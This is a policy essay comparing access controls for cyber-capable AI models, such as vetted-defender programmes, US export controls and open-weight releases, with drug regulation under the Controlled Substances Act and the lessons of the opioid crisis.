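Anthropic began by choosing organisations for their importance to everyone else's security. It had found that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners that received the model in April, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. When it expanded the project in June, it planned to prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release of such a model.

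On October 6, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into an expanded programme with three tiers, all of which include its most capable models. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. The programme relaxes the filters that, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), block most cybersecurity work in its general models.

Google also started with vetted defenders when it launched Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Its Fairwind Program offers them the model without its cybersecurity guardrails, according to Shao.

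OpenAI similarly offers GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model, to approved organisations. Checking a user's purpose is harder in biology than in security testing, because a security tester can show that a system's owner has agreed to an attack, but no single owner's consent can establish that a biology experiment is safe for the public.

### What the government did in 2026

The federal government began with a voluntary scheme. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could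 work with officials to select those partners. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release, and it created no rights enforceable in court. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order contained no criteria for choosing the partners.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Officials cited reports that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The law firm HSF Kramer says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, but its systems could not distinguish them from other users.

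On June 26, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access. During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

The government influenced OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 without a formal order. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began on June 26 with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but they had still not published it on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models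 it covered.

### Fast action and fair procedure

The CSA gives people who lose access much more protection. To revoke a registration, the DEA must normally explain its grounds in writing and offer a hearing. The Act lists the permitted grounds, which include a drug felony, a false application and the loss of a state licence, so manufacturers and doctors know them in advance. A registrant who loses can ask a federal appeals court to review the decision.

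Anthropic had little of this protection in June. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on public notice and court review, though companies can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution. One customer, the legal technology company Legion, sued over the directive because its Canadian teams had lost access.

The security case for acting quickly is serious. If users find a way around a model's safeguards, the method can spread within hours, and thirty days' notice would give attackers time to use it. A detailed public explanation might also teach them the method. A hosted model is unusually easy to pause and restore, so a mistaken order need not do permanent damage. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may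 need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models.

It objects to secret and unlimited discretion. Without public rules, it argues, an administration could give early access to one political party and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's. HSF Kramer doubts that the review scheme is truly voluntary when a developer that stays out may face sudden export controls. Companies that want to avoid those controls have reason to accept informal requests, which leave little for a court to review.

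Drug law shows that officials can act quickly and still be subject to review. If the DEA finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, it can suspend a registration before any hearing. It must state its findings, and the registrant can contest them afterwards. Emergency scheduling orders are less open to challenge, but they expire. A similar power over AI could let officials halt a model immediately, then require them to justify the halt to a judge within days, with sensitive evidence under seal. The June directive ended after 18 days only because officials chose to lift it.

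### How drug gatekeepers failed with opioids

Clear rules and licences did not stop the opioid crisis. In 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that the DEA had been slow to respond as opioid abuse spread. According to the review, the DEA raised the national production quota for oxycodone by more than 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013. The agency did not cut the quota significantly until 2017.

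Manufacturers and distributors reported their oxycodone shipments to a DEA database called ARCOS, which recorded deliveries to individual pharmacies. After a court released part of the database in 2019, The Washington Post counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the shipments from 2006 to 2012. The Inspector General found that the DEA had not used its data effectively to detect diversion. The agency's central database of suspicious orders held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors.

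The private gatekeepers were no more reliable. Each earned money when a sale went ahead, and each could rely on someone else to justify it. A distributor could point to a pharmacy's registration, a pharmacist to a doctor's prescription, and a doctor to a patient's complaint of pain.

The conflict was sharpest where one person did several of these jobs. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices in 2010 were in Florida. These doctors could diagnose the pain, write the prescription and sell the tablets. Florida then tightened its rules on pain clinics and barred most office sales of the strongest opioids. Its death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by about half between 2010 and 2012. Police raids and a new prescription database came in the same period, so the ban on office sales can't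 explain the whole decline.

### When the seller vets the buyer

AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, because they judge whether applicants are trustworthy and earn more when they approve them. Shao reports that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase sales to businesses, and that the research firm Gartner expects spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Partner firms also profit from wider use. None of this proves that OpenAI has approved unsuitable customers, and a major attack by a Daybreak customer would badly harm the company. Opioid distributors faced a similar risk and later agreed to pay billions of dollars in settlements.

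Developers have better tools than the drug industry had, because they can monitor a hosted model while customers use it, whereas a distributor can't track its tablets after delivery. But the DEA's experience with ARCOS shows that records do little good unless someone has the duty and the incentive to act on them.

An outside body could supply some of that incentive by setting the criteria for approval, checking a sample of decisions against the logs and hearing appeals from applicants. Developers could also publish how many customers they approve, refuse and remove at each level, so that outsiders would notice if standards were loosening rapidly. Anthropic has suggested an independent body to run large cybersecurity projects, but did not propose that it vet customers.

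Such a body would also have to watch for wrongful refusals. When regulators and insurers turned against opioid prescribing in the 2010s, some doctors abruptly cut off patients who had taken the drugs for years. In AI, people outside large organisations are the most likely to lose out. An independent security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue but currently can't apply for Red.

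## Where the comparison fails: copying, variants and substitutes

Controls on oxycodone depend on scarcity. A patient who swallows a tablet uses it up, a thief who steals a thousand tablets has only a thousand to sell, and the DEA's quota limits how many are made. Model weights can be copied, so an AI developer can keep a model scarce only by keeping the weights private, and some developers publish theirs.

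On April 24, 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the weights of its V4-Pro model on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell them. Six days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview from roughly 50 organisations to about 120. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter essay, points out that the government cannot apply any limits it puts on Mythos to weights that are already public.

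### Copies that nobody can recall

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the file is 1.6 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about 3.6 hours. The actual time depends on how precisely the developer stores the numbers, and would be 1.8 hours at half a byte each or 7.1 hours at two bytes. The copy works as well as the original, which stays where it was. If every holder passed on one copy every 3.6 hours, a single file would become more than a million in about three days.

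A developer can't solve this by publishing only part of a model. In *Structured access*, Toby Shevlane describes model weights as both information and a tool, and argues that anyone who knows enough to use the tool for good can also misuse it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online.

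Copying also weakens safety testing. When a drug company tests a batch of tablets, the result holds for the whole batch, and someone who tampers with a few tablets affects only those few. Evaluators of an open-weight AI model test one file, but anyone who downloads it can alter it, remove its safeguards, combine it with other models or connect it to software tools. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain therefore argue that a safety test of a released model provides little information about its altered copies. Nobody has to test those copies before using them, and the original developer may not know they exist.

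Toh and Jain would still let developers publish the weights of weaker models, because open weights allow private use, independent checks and adaptation to neglected languages. They would keep only the strongest models off public download sites. They concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish anyway, so their scheme would make the spread of powerful models rarer and more expensive but would not end it.

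A hosted model is easier to control than a drug, although a published one is harder. The host can repair a safeguard for everyone at once, whereas a doctor can't weaken a tablet after the patient leaves the pharmacy. Hosting doesn't fully contain a model's capabilities, however, because rivals can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes hostile distillation as "profoundly difficult to stop".

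### Variants of a controlled item

Drug makers have long evaded the schedules by changing a molecule slightly. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. Most courts read the act to require that an analogue have a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug. It must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or a seller must claim or intend that it does. The law treats an analogue intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug.

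The rule is flexible but hard to apply. Prosecutors have to prove similarity in each case, and chemists disagree about how similar is "substantially similar". In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a defendant must also have known that the law controlled the substance, or known the features that made it an analogue. Some sellers tried to avoid the rule by labelling their products as not for human consumption.

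Class scheduling avoids most of this work. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, made permanent the class-wide control that the DEA had imposed by temporary order in 2018. It places in Schedule I any unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule. A laboratory can establish the structure from a sample, so prosecutors don't need to prove what the substance does to people. But the class includes substances nobody has tested, some of which may be harmless or medically useful. The Act also made registration easier for some researchers.

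Toh and Jain don't borrow either rule, but an AI version would need some feature that officials can check as reliably as a molecule's structure. Altered copies are the easier case. A law could cover any model derived from a listed one, and an investigator with both files could often prove the link, because a lightly altered copy keeps most of the original's numbers. But the class would be enormous. Toh and Jain note that public repositories hold millions of models, many of them altered versions of a fairly small number of originals. A version adapted for translation would fall into the same class as one adapted for break-ins. That could be right if both can still do the dangerous work, but officials would have to test each copy to find out.

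Independently trained models share no weights, so officials would have to define the class some other way. The EU's AI Act uses training computation, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can estimate that figure before training begins, but Toh and Jain warn that its link to capability weakens as training methods improve. Officials could instead define the class by what a model can do. They would face the main difficulty of the analogue rule, because someone would have to test each model before anyone knew whether the law covered it, and a person who downloaded an untested model would have no fair warning.

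Class rules also need help from foreign governments. China controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2019, and direct shipments to the United States fell. Traffickers in Mexico then made fentanyl from Chinese precursor chemicals. An American rule could apply to Americans who host or use DeepSeek's models, but it could not stop the company from publishing another one.

### What happened when drug supply shrank

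In October 2014, the DEA moved hydrocodone combination products, then the country's most widely prescribed opioid painkillers, from Schedule III to Schedule II. Patients could no longer get automatic refills, and prescriptions for these products fell 26 per cent between June 2013 and June 2015.

In *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018) tested whether trade moved to cryptomarkets, which are anonymous online markets that take digital currency. Their software collected listings from 31 of these markets, typically every two weeks, between September 2013 and July 2016. The researchers used customer reviews as a stand-in for sales and tested whether the trend in each drug's share of sales changed after the rescheduling.

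By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7 per cent of drug sales by US sellers (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 16.0). The researchers estimated that the share would have been 6.7 per cent (3.7 to 9.6) without the rescheduling. They found no significant shift for prescription sedatives, stimulants or steroids, or for prescription opioids from sellers abroad, so a general boom in online drug dealing is unlikely to explain the increase. Buyers also moved to stronger drugs. Fentanyl was the least-sold of four prescription opioids just before the rescheduling and the second most sold by July 2016.

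These results have serious limits. Martin and colleagues measured shares of sales, not quantities, and could not see where buyers lived. Their 6.7 per cent figure is a projection from about a year of volatile data. Cryptomarket customers are also mostly young men, who are not typical hydrocodone patients. The Pharmaceutical Journal quoted the researchers as saying they could not rule out other causes. The study is good evidence that an illegal substitute grew, but it doesn't show how many of the lost prescriptions that substitute replaced.

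The effects of a cut in drug supply can fade within months. In mid-1995, the US federal government disrupted the supply of the methamphetamine precursor ephedrine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and drug arrests had nearly done so within eighteen months. The data came from California, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

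Later limits on precursors had a similarly mixed result. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that state restrictions on cold medicines containing them cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. But LAist reported that more potent methamphetamine was arriving from Mexico as domestic production declined.

### The gap between open and restricted models

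An AI user who cannot get a restricted model can turn to an open one, so the value of the restriction depends on how much worse the open one is. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* gives March 2026 scores of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,424 for DeepSeek on LM Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing models. Under the standard Elo formula, the stronger model's expected share of votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)), or about 61 per cent, so voters would still prefer DeepSeek's answer in almost two comparisons out of five.

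That score probably understates the gap in hacking ability, because it predates the release of both V4-Pro and Mythos Preview and voters mostly judge ordinary answers. In an Anthropic test of building attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did. As of early May, nobody had published a comparison of how well Mythos and V4-Pro find software flaws.

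Other estimates measure the gap in time. Ee and Kraprayoon put it at about eight months, based on past trends. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of six to nine months. Mythos Preview launched in April 2026, so that range would put an open equivalent between October 2026 and January 2027. But both estimates are for models in general, and a particular skill may spread faster or more slowly.

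Vagle writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that open-weight models are surging in popularity in the United States. The Stimson Center notes that open models are often cheaper than closed ones and can run privately on users' own machines. Their growth is therefore poor evidence that limits on Mythos drove anyone to DeepSeek. Talk of banning Chinese models in the United States had begun by July, when Techdirt attacked the idea in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

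### What a delay is worth

A restriction that lasts eight months may still be worth having. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that limited access gives defenders an "adaptation buffer", time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tools. Restriction can bring more lasting benefits for software than it did for methamphetamine. A repaired flaw stays repaired on every system that installs the patch, whereas most of the benefits of the 1995 disruption had disappeared within eighteen months.

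Defenders have to use the time, though. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Developers must test each patch because a bad one can do great damage, as the security firm CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. Hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to install new tools. Ee and Kraprayoon want the government to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install them.

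The Stimson Center is more sceptical. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but argues that limiting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and draws money away from stronger defences. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Both sides agree that restriction gains only a little time, so they disagree mainly about the drawbacks of gaining it. The case for delay looks weaker in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than patching a program.

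### Computing power as a precursor

Model weights are easy to copy, but they run on chips that are not, so officials could treat computing power somewhat as drug law treats precursor chemicals. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrows from banking, where firms must verify who their customers are, and does not use the drug comparison. Under its proposal, cloud computing companies would identify customers whose use passed a set amount, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

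Rented computing is easier to control than chips that have been sold. Egan and Heim point out that a government cannot recall a chip after export or control what its owner does with it, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses and cut off access at any time. The cloud market is also concentrated, with most providers based in the United States. This concentration matters because Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success of the 1995 operation to a "highly concentrated input supply market", in a passage quoted in the blog post *It's hard to change a market*. They doubted that the government could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less centralised.

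Chips are in some ways a better target for controls than ephedrine, since a new supplier needs far more than a chemical plant. But making methamphetamine uses up the ephedrine, while a chip keeps working for years, so cutting off new chips leaves the existing stock in use. Officials would also have to keep revising the threshold as developers learned to train models with less computing.

The proposal has a larger gap, because Egan and Heim address the training of new models and leave the computing needed to run finished ones to later work. DeepSeek has already trained V4-Pro, which uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3 per cent, for each token (a word or fragment of one). According to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, serving many users would take serious infrastructure, but a team looking for flaws in one target could manage with a single high-memory machine.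 Chip controls could therefore limit mass use of an open model more easily than they could prevent a single targeted attack.

### One model, many abilities

A drug may have several effects, but a general AI model can write software, translate letters, explain chemistry and find security flaws. Restricting the whole model because it can find security flaws would also burden people with no interest in hacking. The Stimson Center argues that poorer countries gain most from open models because they can adapt them cheaply to local needs.

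Hosting lets a provider separate the abilities to some extent. The extra protections on Anthropic's Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and did not affect most other uses. The separation was imperfect, and at first Anthropic did not tell users when the distillation filter had moved them to a weaker model. Researchers objected, and two days after the release the company apologised and made the switch visible. The publisher of an open model has no such filter to adjust. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but after release it cannot control what other people train the model to do.

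### Whether weights are speech

Some lawyers argue that AI is a form of expression, which nobody argues about oxycodone tablets. If courts accept the argument about AI, the First Amendment will limit what a licensing system can do.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that weights probably aren't protected as speech. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated his source code as expression because programmers read and discuss it, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher place weights with object code because people don't discuss the trillions of individual parameters. They think that training algorithms probably are protected, because people write, teach and debate them. But the Bernstein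 ruling is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

The opposing argument is that a language model's function is to produce language, so its mechanical and expressive parts cannot be separated. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source. It also compares a developer's choice of training data and guardrails to an editor's choices. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by Zvi, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants lawyers to find cases that would establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Zvi replies that governments already regulate many things that are also speech.

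The outcome may depend on how Congress writes the rule. If Congress bars publication of a file because the file can break into computers, the government can argue it is regulating what the file does. If officials withhold approval until a model stops giving certain answers, they come much closer to regulating content, and Barthold's argument becomes stronger. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think a rule against models that help people make biological weapons could survive that test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid legal training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

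Even if weights are speech, Congress could probably require a licence to publish them if the system had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government had to justify each refusal. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights prove to be speech. The DEA's procedures already include published grounds and court review, but an agency that took nine years to decide a petition, as the DEA has on average, would be too slow.
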